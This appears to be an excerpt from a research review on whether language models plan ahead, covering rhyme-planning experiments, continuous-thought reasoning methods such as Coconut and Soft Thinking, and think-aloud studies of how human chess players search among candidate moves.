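These results show that the early representation of the rhyme affects the whole line, but they concern a class of words rather than individual words. Each average covered openings that ended in various words, so it mostly preserved what those words had in common. The model could have represented two candidate words without this method detecting them.

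Maar and colleagues also tried to steer towards individual words. They built vectors from couplets that strongly suggested either "night" or "light", then applied them after an opening that ended in "tight". The steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than they achieved with whole rhyme classes. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. The test used only one opening, and steering towards a word does not show that the model already represented it.

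Gemma 2 9B seems to turn the rhyme constraint into a word quite late. Two attention heads retrieve information from the end of the first line throughout the second line, but this information usually affects the output only towards the end of the second line. In four couplets, copying only these heads' outputs from a steered run recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect. Later layers convert the information into specific words. The researchers also found a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night" and is active at the line break after the first line, but not after the second.

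### Information at the line break that most models do not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average, and tested the probes on another 200. Similar probes on ordinary text predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did, but the probes on couplets did much better, especially in larger models.

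A probe can predict a word even if the model doesn't represent one. If the activations contain only the sound "-ight", the probe can learn to give high scores to common words such as "night" and "light". Ma and Rui often counted a prediction as correct if the right word was among the probe's top five guesses, but a probe could produce the same five words from the sound alone.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching to see which models depended on this information. They prepared five pairs of openings, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". For each pair, they copied activations from the second opening into the first and counted how often the model's line rhymed with the last word of the second opening ("fear" in this example).

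In Gemma 3 27B, copying the activations at the line break in a single layer changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, wide because there were few openings). Copying every layer's activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 67% of samples in Gemma 3 27B and in no more than 7% in the other 13 models. Most of those 13 depended on the last word of the first line, even though some also had rhyme information at the line break.

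In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Patching the activity of the neuron layers at the line break had no effect. This suggests that the model mainly carries the sound to the line break and doesn't work out candidate words there, although patching a few layers at a time could miss a computation spread over many.

In smaller models, the line break seems to matter even less. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) adapted the Haiku experiment to four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. The intervention worked best at or next to the last token before the rhyme, where it could affect the next word directly.

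When Jacopin injected a word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the word usually appeared immediately. In one set of 720 samples, it was the first word of the line 703 times, and the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

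Jacopin treats the results as a limit on how widely the Haiku finding applies, not as a refutation. The models are much smaller than Haiku, and the search for features began with those that directly promote rhyming words, so it could have missed a plan in another form. But replacing all the activations did not depend on finding any features, so it is stronger evidence that these small models do not plan the rhyme at the line break.

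### Planning one word

Other studies have found evidence of planning for only one specific word at a time. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for planning. First, a feature must promote a particular later token. Second, suppressing that feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output.

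They gave the carrot opening to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No features met both conditions. Some features responded to sounds and others to phrases expressing compulsion, such as "had to grab". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word. The Anthropic researchers had expected to find a similar process in Haiku.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. While it was writing a formula that would contain "(n+2)", a feature for the "2" was active before the model reached it. Suppressing this feature made the model switch from the formula to a recursive function, which calls itself. Both are possible solutions, but the experiment doesn't show that the model represented the recursive function before the feature was suppressed.

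The two conditions could not have identified an unchosen plan, because the later token must appear in the model's normal output for suppression to remove it. In Haiku's original couplet, "rabbit" could qualify as a planned word but "habit" could not, even if the model had represented a complete line leading to it.

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They distinguish forward planning, in which an early representation causes a later word, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words leading up to that later word. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" correctly, it had to anticipate "accountant". Only the largest of the five models did this consistently.

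Setting the features for the planned word, "accountant", to zero made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze the model's other features, so the "accountant" features favour "an" both directly and through other features that prepare the article. This is a clear case of a planned word affecting the text before it, though that text is only one word.

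The results for couplets were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen used 985 opening lines, and the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. It often represented a rhyme with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. For a rhyme with "stayed", these might be the vowel "ai" and the consonant "d", which "laid", "made" and "shade" all share.

Changing the sound features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, but the changed words did not make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and kept steering, the model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones. The models seem to keep track of the rhyme while writing much of the line without preparing for it.

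In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a specific end word shortly before writing it, such as one for "night" before "in the night". A feature for a word is closer to a planned continuation than a feature for a sound, but it covered only a short phrase and a single ending.

### Points where a text could go several ways

Outside poetry, researchers have studied how a model's final answer depends on the words it happens to write first. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks. At each token in a written answer, they tried alternative tokens, let the model continue many times and recorded the final answers. In some cases, changing a single token sharply changed which answer was most likely. This shows that several continuations were possible, but the researchers examined only outputs.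 Each continuation came from a separate run, so the model need not have represented more than one at the branching point.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked inside Llama 3.2 3B while it reasoned in writing. In one problem, a seller makes a 10% profit by selling at 27.50, and the model has to find the profit or loss at 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but partway through its reasoning, the model wrote "loss". Its most likely final answer then changed sharply to a 3% loss.

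Steering the activations often led the model to the correct answer before that word, but almost never after it. Across the tokens of this example, steering success correlated moderately (0.57) with the probability of the correct answer without steering, both on a logarithmic scale. Zur and colleagues suggest that steering works best while alternative paths are still open.

The same pattern could arise even if the model represented no paths to the answers, because the same increase in log odds changes an unlikely answer's probability less. Suppose that steering always raises an answer's log odds by 2. An answer at 50% would rise to about 88%, a gain of 38 percentage points, but an answer at 0.1% would rise to about 0.7%, a gain of only about 0.6 points.

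In the second experiment, Zur and colleagues tested whether activations contain information about answers the model might still give. They trained a probe on ten algebra problems to predict the probabilities of the final answers from the activations at each token. They measured its error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual probabilities match. The error was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for a probe that used a different model's activations on the same text. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85.

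The first model's activations therefore seem to contain some information about its likely answers that isn't in the text, although the text alone reveals a great deal. But a distribution such as 60% for profit and 40% for loss doesn't describe the reasoning that would lead to either answer. A single number representing uncertainty between the two could be enough to produce that distribution.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, came closer to testing for whole alternatives. They used path-finding tasks with more than one correct path, and asked whether activations contained information about a correct path that the model did not write. To do this, they compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes and measured the mutual information between them:

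I(A; B) = sum over a and b of p(a, b) × log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

This measure is zero when the codes for A and B are independent, and higher when knowing one helps predict the other. The activations preserved information about correct continuations that the models did not write. How strongly they preserved it varied with task difficulty and model quality.

This is some evidence that models retain information about alternatives to what they write. However, mutual information is an average over a dataset, and the researchers say their method cannot interpret individual prompts. Like the averages from Leela, this result doesn't show that the model represents both paths on the same input, or that the unchosen path affects what the model writes.

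### Looking for two lead-ups

Maar and colleagues have already written questions that could provide a more direct test. Each has two reasonable answers that take different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale" for "What large mammal is endangered?" Steering the model towards one noun made both that noun and its article more likely.

A researcher could look for features of both nouns at the question mark, then remove each noun's features separately. If removing "elephant" lowered the logit of "an" and removing "whale" lowered the logit of "a", the model would be using each noun to support the article that comes before it. The researcher would record logits rather than probabilities because lowering one article's logit automatically raises the other's probability, which could be mistaken for an effect of the noun.

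An article ("a" or "an") is a very short lead-up, so couplets would be a stronger test. Researchers could look at the line break for features that prepare a comparison ending in "rabbit" and for others that prepare a phrase like "a powerful habit". Suppressing each end word should weaken its own lead-up but not the other's. If the model represents only the end words at the line break, it is probably working out the rest as it writes. Researchers would also need to repeat the test on larger models, since planning for specific words seems to get stronger with size.

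## Language models that reason in continuous vectors

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. When two possible next steps are almost equally good, such a model still has to write down just one. Since 2024, researchers have trained models that pass a vector instead of text from one step to the next, in the hope that the vector can represent several possible steps at once.

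Small models trained from scratch on graph puzzles seem to represent several candidates in parallel, although their vectors record which points they have reached rather than the routes to them. In models first trained to predict ordinary text, most of the evidence suggests that the vectors either represent a single path or barely affect the answer.

### Feeding a vector back into the model

The best-known method is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). An ordinary language model turns the vector from its last layer into token probabilities, picks a token and looks up that token's input vector. Coconut skips these steps and uses the last layer's vector, called a continuous thought, as the next input. After a set number of continuous thoughts, a marker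 switches the model back to writing text.

The researchers started from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and first trained it on written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts, later the first two steps, and so on until only the answer remained in words. The training penalised only errors in the remaining text, so a continuous thought had to help the model predict that text but didn't have to represent the step it replaced. Representing several possible steps might help more than settling on one.

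To test this, Hao and colleagues built ProsQA, a set of puzzles about made-up categories. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The model has to follow a chain of facts to the answer, and many chains don't lead there.

In one puzzle, Alex belongs to four categories. When Hao and colleagues made the model switch to text after one continuous thought, it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus", one of the four. After two thoughts, it gave the highest probability, 0.87, to "rorpus", a category that follows from "grimpus", another of the four. The researchers compared this to breadth-first search, which examines everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on.

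However, the comparison relies on next-word probabilities. As the couplets showed, a model can split its probability between several words without representing what would follow each one. The accuracy figures also call for caution because they are percentages of correct answers on ProsQA and on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Version of GPT-2 | ProsQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Writes out its reasoning | 77.5 | 42.9 |
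| Answers at once, trained without reasoning | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Coconut's staged training, with fixed "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Coconut's staged training, with no thoughts at all | 95.5 | 21.6 |

On ProsQA, nearly all of Coconut's advantage over written reasoning comes from its staged training, since a model trained in the same stages without continuous thoughts did almost as well. On arithmetic, the continuous thoughts clearly helped, but written reasoning was still better.

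### A sum of every node reached so far

Zhu, Hao and colleagues proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) that a vector can, in theory, support a breadth-first search. They reduced puzzles like those in ProsQA to graphs, where nodes stand for categories and arrows for facts. The model receives a start node and two candidate nodes, and has to pick the one reachable from the start node by following the arrows.

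In their construction, each continuous thought is the sum of the vectors for all the nodes reached so far, scaled to length 1:

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × sum of u_v over every node v in V_c

Here V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, |V_c| is its size, and u_v is the vector for node v. When a network stores several items as a sum like this, researchers call it superposition.

A two-layer transformer can compute each thought from the previous one. The first layer copies the nodes at both ends of each arrow into that arrow's token. In the second layer, the current thought attends to arrows that start at a node already in the sum, and adds the nodes they point to. The network then removes nodes with very small weights and gives the rest equal weight.

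Suppose a graph has seven arrows: R→A, R→B, A→C, B→C, B→D, C→E and F→D. The model starts at R and has to decide between E and F.

| Thought | Nodes in the sum | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|
| Start | R | 1 |
| Step 1 | R, A, B | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |
| Step 2 | R, A, B, C, D | 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 |
| Step 3 | R, A, B, C, D, E | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 |

In step 1, the arrows from R add A and B. In step 2, A's arrow adds C, and B's arrows add C and D. Two arrows lead to C, but the network evens out the nodes' weights. In step 3, C's arrow adds E. F's arrow never contributes, because F is never in the sum.

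The model then compares the last thought with each candidate. The node vectors are at right angles to one another, so the thought's dot product is about 0.41 with E's vector and 0 with F's, and the model picks E. If it had written out its steps, it would have had to choose between A and B at the start, and going from B to D would have led to a dead end.

The theorem covers all graphs up to a chosen size and all inputs up to a chosen length. One two-layer transformer with fixed parameters always picks the reachable candidate in these cases, as long as the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter (the most steps needed to get from any node to another that it can reach). The proof assumes that the token vectors are exactly at right angles and uses vectors whose number of entries grows in proportion to the vocabulary. With fewer entries, the nodes would interfere with one another.

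In the best known result for written reasoning, a transformer of fixed depth needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Continuous thoughts need far fewer steps because the diameter is always smaller than the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues did not prove that written reasoning needs this many steps, so a faster written method may exist.

### Reached nodes without their routes

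In the example, one route to E goes through A and another goes through B. The last thought contains E but doesn't record how the model got there. Deleting the arrow from B to C leaves only the route through A, and deleting the arrow from A to C instead leaves only the route through B, but neither deletion changes any of the thoughts. The model therefore can't determine from the thoughts which first step leads to E.

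Ordinary breadth-first search programs can recover the route because they store, for each node, the node they reached it from. The construction doesn't need this record, because the puzzle only requires finding which candidate is reachable. A model could still recover a route by working backwards from E through the list of arrows and the earlier thoughts, but this would take further computation.

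Unequal weights help only a little. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, analyses a version that doesn't even out the weights:

new weight of v = old weight of v + μ × (total old weight of the reached nodes with an arrow to v)

Here μ measures how strongly the model follows arrows. If μ is 1 and R starts with a weight of 1, then after two steps C has a weight of 2 and D has a weight of 1. Deleting either arrow into C reduces its weight to 1. The weight shows how many arrows from reached nodes lead to C, but not which nodes they come from.

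The Sokoban network's path channels contain more information than the sum of nodes, because they give a direction for each square. The sum is more like a map of every square the box could reach, without directions. It represents several possible states at once, but to represent two rival plans, it would also need a sequence of steps for each.

### Models trained from scratch

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps. With continuous thoughts, it solved nearly all of them, compared with about 75% for written reasoning and 50% for guessing. A 12-layer model with written reasoning reached 83%.

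The training data showed only one correct path per puzzle, but the continuous thoughts resembled the vectors of all reachable nodes more than those of unreachable ones. They most resembled the vectors of nodes the model had just reached, especially those on the correct path.

The trained model seems to favour one path increasingly over time while keeping weaker traces of others. At the first step, arrows from reachable nodes had an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other arrows. By the fourth step, arrows on the correct path scored 2.23, while the average for all arrows leaving the newest nodes was 0.61.

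The follow-up explains how this can arise when the model is trained on only one path per puzzle. Early in training, μ rises as the model learns to follow arrows. If μ kept rising, the model would put nearly all its weight on the node with the most arrows from reached nodes, which in the example is C after the first step. If the path in the training data went through D instead, a very high μ would increase the training error, so μ levels off and both nodes keep a comparable weight.

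The proof applies to a simplified second layer and assumes that the first layer has already learned to copy the arrows. As an exception, μ grows without limit if the next node on the training path is the one with the most arrows. In the team's experiment, a measure of μ leveled off after about 125 passes through the data.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) provides further evidence that such models use their continuous thoughts. The researchers trained small models from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. The thoughts gave the most probability to the correct next node, but also a substantial share to its wrong neighbours. Removing the thoughts reduced a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

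However, 13.8% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates, so removing the thoughts seems to disrupt the model in other ways too. Removing all of them also doesn't test whether the wrong neighbours matter. A researcher could instead subtract only B's vector from the first thought in the example. If the model uses B to find D, D should be missing from the next thought, but C should remain because A also leads to it.

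### Soft tokens that follow one word

A method called Soft Thinking feeds mixtures of words into existing models without training them further. It replaces the chosen token's input vector with an average over the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

next input = sum of p_k × e_k over every token k

Here p_k is the probability of token k and e_k is its input vector. If "so" has a probability of 60% and "but" has 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "so" plus 0.4 times the vector for "but".

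Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested whether a model then follows both words. They ran QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on competition mathematics problems and collected nearly a million steps. They compared the model's predictions after the mixture with its predictions after each of the two most likely tokens alone. The prediction after the mixture was almost the same as the one after the most likely token, and often completely different from the one after the second most likely token.

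They also mixed two tokens 60–40 at points where the tokens would lead in different directions. The activations reflected both tokens in the first two or three layers, then the first token dominated and the second faded. This resembles the Sokoban level with two equal routes, except that the alternatives here are ways to continue from a single word.

Soft Thinking also averaged lower than ordinary sampling across eight benchmarks for all three models tested (80.1% against 82.4% for QwQ-32B). Adding random noise to the mixtures raised the QwQ-32B average to 83.0%. The noise may help just by changing which token dominates, so this gain doesn't require the model to follow several paths.

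The mixtures also give the model little to explore. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's mixtures were, on average, about as uneven as a 96–4 split between two tokens. Many combined tokens such as different kinds of bracket, which don't correspond to different lines of reasoning. When the researchers fed equal mixtures into another model, Pythia-1B, its output still became concentrated on a few tokens in the final layers. This effect grew during training on text and was absent in a copy with random parameters. But the final layers prepare the model to predict a single next token, so the middle layers could still carry more than one alternative.

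### Continuous thoughts that the model can do without

Unlike Soft Thinking, Coconut trains the model with continuous vectors, so the model can adapt to them. Even so, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that removing the continuous thoughts from four pretrained models reduced their accuracy on ProsQA by at most one percentage point. In GPT-2, the final answer already dominated at the first thought. The model seems to compute the answer while processing the question and then copy it from one thought to the next.

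In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the breadth-first pattern depends on feeding vectors back into the model. They trained a version of GPT-2 in the same stages as Coconut, but with fixed pause tokens. Its predictions showed the same pattern, even though no vector passed from one step to the next.

They then removed the thoughts from Coconut. Accuracy barely changed on the graph puzzles (98.0% to 97.8%), even though the thoughts there seemed to hold several alternatives. On arithmetic, where few thoughts contained more than one intermediate result, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%.

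In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) found much the same in Coconut and CODI, a related method that trains a model's vectors to match those of a model with written reasoning. On arithmetic, they could decode a complete expected solution from the vectors for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems. On ProsQA, the models rarely needed any continuous thoughts. They note that the models might still search while reading the question, so these results are evidence only against search in the continuous thoughts.

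Larger models also seem to make little use of their continuous thoughts. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped the thoughts between unrelated questions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This changed 8% to 23% of the answers, whereas swapping written reasoning changed 53% to 75%. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the thoughts left accuracy at about 61%, while swapping written reasoning lowered it from 62.8% to 43.4%. However, the researchers had trained the models on logic puzzles and tested them on general multiple-choice questions, where the thoughts may have been less useful.

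### Why the results differ

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute much of the difference to training on ordinary text, which rewards a model for settling on one next token. But their results suggest this isn't the whole explanation. When they trained a small model to write out its steps and then trained it with Coconut, its thoughts still showed several alternatives.

The models trained from scratch also had a smaller vocabulary, of only 40 tokens, and simpler puzzles. They learned to predict just the next node after each thought, while the pretrained models learned to write the rest of the solution. Training a pretrained model on the simpler puzzles with only the next node as its target would help to separate these factors.

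The training signal may also affect how many alternatives the vectors hold. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that train the vectors only indirectly, such as Coconut, with methods that tie them to particular written steps. Closer supervision made models less likely to bypass their vectors, but the vectors held fewer alternatives. Even when a vector held several candidates for a step, the model often dropped some before exploring them properly.

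Whether it helps to hold several alternatives depends on the task. In a reachability puzzle, a model that can't yet tell which branch is right benefits from keeping all of them. An arithmetic problem may have several valid solutions, but the model needs only one. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments by Suleymanzade and colleagues in which Coconut and CODI did not benefit from training on additional valid solutions to the same problems.

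Coconut's training can shape a vector to contain whatever helps with later steps, including nodes the model has reached by different routes, whereas a Soft Thinking mixture contains only possible next words. Even if a model kept track of every word in the mixture, it would still have to work out what follows each one.

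## How human chess players generate and compare candidate moves

Researchers often compare chess networks with human players, who weigh candidate moves against each other. By their own accounts, players examine one line at a time. They follow a move for a few turns, drop it, try another and often come back to the first. A person can therefore search among candidate moves without working through two lines at the same time.

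These accounts cover only what a player can put into words. Skilled players recognise familiar patterns within seconds, which may suggest several moves at once before they start to describe any of them.

### De Groot's think-aloud records

Much of this picture comes from experiments that Adriaan de Groot, then a Dutch psychology student and a strong player, ran between 1938 and 1943. De Groot gave players an unfamiliar position from a real game and had them think aloud while choosing a move (*Thought and Choice in Chess*, 1978). The players ranged from amateurs to the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

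De Groot analysed 46 records, with an average thinking time of about 15 minutes. The players examined four or five different first moves on average, although the main positions allowed between 35 and 56. They started afresh from the position on the board about nine times, so roughly half of these starts returned to a move they had already examined.

One of the weaker players made ten fresh starts. The player examined a knight capture three times in a row, then a pawn advance, a rook move, the knight capture again, a bishop move, the pawn advance again and the bishop move twice more. After 16 minutes, the player chose the bishop move.

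In 29 of the 46 records, the player returned to a move after examining a different one. Players did this an average of 1.9 times per record, but 3.8 times in a position that had no clear solution and did not lend itself to general plans.

De Groot called this pattern progressive deepening. The player returns to the same move several times, looking further ahead or considering more replies each time. In one master's record, the same rook move comes up in all four stages of thinking. The master looked briefly at two other moves in the second stage, then followed them several moves deep in the third.

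According to de Groot, players return to moves because they drop them early on weak evidence, which may be a single disappointing line. If the alternatives are no better, players lower their standards and look again at the move that came closest to meeting their original expectations.

This kind of search requires some memory, but the player doesn't have to keep whole lines in mind. Suppose a knight move seems to win a pawn, a rook move seems to change nothing, and a bishop move seems to lose a pawn. The player can compare the three by remembering each move and its result. If the knight move turns out to have a flaw, the player can go back to the rook move and work out its line again.

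Players often seem to have stopped searching once they found a line that satisfied them. In about 85% of the records, they chose the move they had examined last.

### How much grandmasters search

De Groot found little difference in how far ahead five grandmasters and five experts (strong players below master level) calculated in the same position, though he had expected stronger players to calculate further.

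| Average per player | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Different first moves | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Fresh starts | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Returns after examining another move | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Longest line, counting both sides' moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Thinking time in minutes | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| De Groot's rating of the chosen move | 8.2 | 5.2 |

The grandmasters nevertheless chose much better moves. Four of the five chose moves that would almost certainly have won the game, while none of the experts did. De Groot concluded that grandmasters quickly recognise what matters in a position, so the lines they examine are more relevant.

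A memory test supported this explanation. Four players, including Euwe and de Groot, saw each position for a few seconds and then reconstructed it. Over 14 positions, Euwe and de Groot each earned 93% of the possible points, compared with 68% for an expert and 51% for a weaker player.

Ten players and one position are too few to establish how search depends on skill. Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated the think-aloud study with 22 players and two positions in *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011). Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

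Stronger and weaker players differ more in how they search when positions are harder. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, found that stronger players looked further ahead, searched faster and examined more positions on complex problems. The figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times as high as in earlier studies. A player who searches little in one position may therefore be capable of searching much more, and the same could be true of a network.

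### Kotov's advice to examine each move once

The Soviet grandmaster Alexander Kotov, whose book *Think Like a Grandmaster* appeared in Russian in 1970 and in English in 1971, advised players not to return to candidate moves they had already analysed. The Chess.com article *Kotov Syndrome* summarises his method in three steps: find the candidate moves, analyse each one and its branches only once, and compare the final positions.

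Kotov wanted to change how players think, and his *Think Like a Grandmaster* starts with examples of players who analyse the same variations again and again, according to a Chess.com review. The reviewer doubts that most top players analyse as rigidly as Kotov recommends.

In 17 of de Groot's 46 records, the player never returned to a move after leaving it, as Kotov recommends. But the weaker players were the least likely to return. One of them spent 28 minutes on nine first moves without returning to any, which de Groot regarded as a failure to organise the search. A lack of returns can therefore mean that the position was easy or that the player searched badly.

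Some players consider their candidate moves one at a time. In *Thinking aloud indicators in chess players' complex problem-solving in a three-move experiment*, Przewoźnik and Biela show one player's record with 27 lines but only three first moves. Six lines start with a rook capture, three with one pawn move and 18 with another pawn move, which the player chose. The player went through the rook capture and recapture twice before looking further ahead, but did not return to the rook capture after moving on.

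Listing all the candidates in advance can also be difficult. According to a book review on Lichess, the chess author Boris Zlotnik objects that players in a complex position may not find every candidate until they start calculating. A line that almost works can suggest a new version of the same idea. One of de Groot's grandmasters found the best move only after six minutes, while calculating what would follow a different first move.

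Grandmaster Rafael Leitão writes in *The Candidate Moves Technique* that no grandmaster calculates in Kotov's way, though he considers the idea of candidate moves very useful.

### How the first idea affects the search

If players examine moves one at a time, the first move they think of may matter a lot. *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) examined how skilled players generate options. Later researchers tested whether experts do well to generate only a few options and pick the first.

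In a 2022 study by Medvegy and colleagues, 34 players generated an average of 3.11 moves per position. They often chose the first move they generated as the best, and the quality of their moves fell from the first to the third.

Raab, Klenk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 92 generally weaker players (*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, 2026). For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four minutes to calculate and make a final choice.

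The players generated 2.2 moves on average, and the first was not significantly better than the later ones. They ended up choosing the first move only 37.3% of the time. A player picking at random from two or three moves would choose the first between a third and half of the time, so this figure shows no clear preference for it.

Stronger players tended to list more moves, although Raab and colleagues had expected them to list fewer. The correlation between players' ratings in fast online games and the number of moves they listed ranged from 0.23 to 0.44 across positions. The instructions asked players for other candidates, so these counts may not match how many moves they consider in a normal game.

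A good first idea can also keep players from finding a better one, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, studied it using positions with two forced checkmates. One was a smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. It took the attacker five moves, while a less familiar solution took three.

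Researchers asked chess players to find the quickest checkmate, but once the players had noticed a longer solution, a smothered mate, they seemed unable to see the shorter one. Scientific American reports that players did find the shorter solution on a nearly identical board, where a bishop's different position ruled out the smothered mate.

Eye movements help to explain the failure. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010), by the same researchers, reports that the first idea draws players' attention towards information that fits it and away from information that doesn't, even when they believe they are looking for alternatives. Their spoken reports could therefore suggest a wider search than the one they carried out.

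The effect weakens when the familiar move is clearly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 novices and 17 experts. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere.

The chess players seem never to have examined the shorter checkmate, whereas in most of its forgotten puzzles, Leela represents the line behind the correct move but plays something else.

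### Estimating depth from players' moves

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated how far people look ahead by fitting a search model to each person's moves, without asking them to think aloud. The participants played a game simpler than chess, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 by 9 board and try to get four in a row.

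The model estimates the value of a position by counting patterns, such as unfinished rows, and always explores the line that currently has the highest estimated value. Suppose it gives two candidate moves values of 2.3 and 1.8. It explores the first and finds a reply that reduces that move's value to 0.3, so it switches to the second. If a reply then reduces the second move's value to 0.1, the model returns to the first.

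This resembles progressive deepening. A program can explore the positions one at a time because it compares stored values.

In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted 40.8% of moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. In another experiment, 30 people played over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points, the units of chess ratings. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Estimated planning depth also increased with experience among 1,000 mobile app users who had each played at least 100 games.

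These results don't contradict de Groot's, because his experts were already strong players and most of the people in the four-in-a-row studies were learning a new game.

The model's estimated depth was typically four to six moves, more than players reported. Van Opheusden and colleagues caution that players probably plan the later moves only loosely. They also note that the model often continues its search without changing its choice.

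In newer work, *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* used networks trained on a very large set of four-in-a-row games to estimate how predictable people's moves are and to find ways to improve the search model. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) suggests that people judge unfamiliar games through quick, shallow simulations. For comparison, it uses a model of experienced players that expands 636 positions per move, the average estimated from the earlier data.

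### What players cannot report

Recordings of human brain activity suggest how long such a search would take. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of people planning in tasks much simpler than chess. Some recordings show people simulating a sequence at about 0.8 seconds per step, which probably corresponds to conscious planning. Others show sequences with steps 0.04 to 0.2 seconds apart.

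Expanding 636 positions would take about eight and a half minutes at 0.8 seconds each, or about 25 seconds at 0.04 seconds each. The model's steps are therefore unlikely to match a player's conscious thoughts one for one. The brain might evaluate many positions together, or people might reach similar choices with much less search.

Pattern recognition could also produce several candidates at once. *Intelligence and chess* describes a theory in which an expert learns more than 100,000 patterns and links them to information such as possible moves. A position can contain several patterns, and if each one brings a move to mind, a player might have three or four candidates before examining any of them, but would still have to name them one by one.

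Think-aloud records are incomplete in other ways. De Groot noted that the grandmaster Salo Flohr had difficulty thinking aloud, while Alekhine gave little more than a summary. Paul Keres spoke only briefly and made confident judgements that de Groot thought must rest on intuition.

The records therefore show that players can deliberately compare moves by considering one line at a time, so a network that represents only one line at a time might also be comparing moves. The records don't rule out that the brain represents several lines at once, since a player describing a knight move might still have information about a bishop move active in the brain.

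### Measuring the same things in a network

To compare a network with human players fairly, researchers would need to measure at least four things.

| Measure | Finding in people | Test for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of first moves | Four or five in about 15 minutes | Count the first moves whose continuations affect the network's choice |
| Length of each line | Up to nearly seven moves on average among strong players | Find the last move in each line that affects the choice of its first move |
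| Returns to earlier candidates | Players returned in 29 of 46 records | Check whether a line fades and later becomes active again |
| Neglect of good unfamiliar moves | A familiar checkmate hid a shorter one | Remove the familiar solution and check whether another line appears |

De Groot's averages for the number of first moves leave out moves that a player mentioned at the start but never investigated. A researcher counting a network's candidate moves should similarly leave out any move if there is no sign that the network represents what follows it, even if the policy gives the move a high probability.

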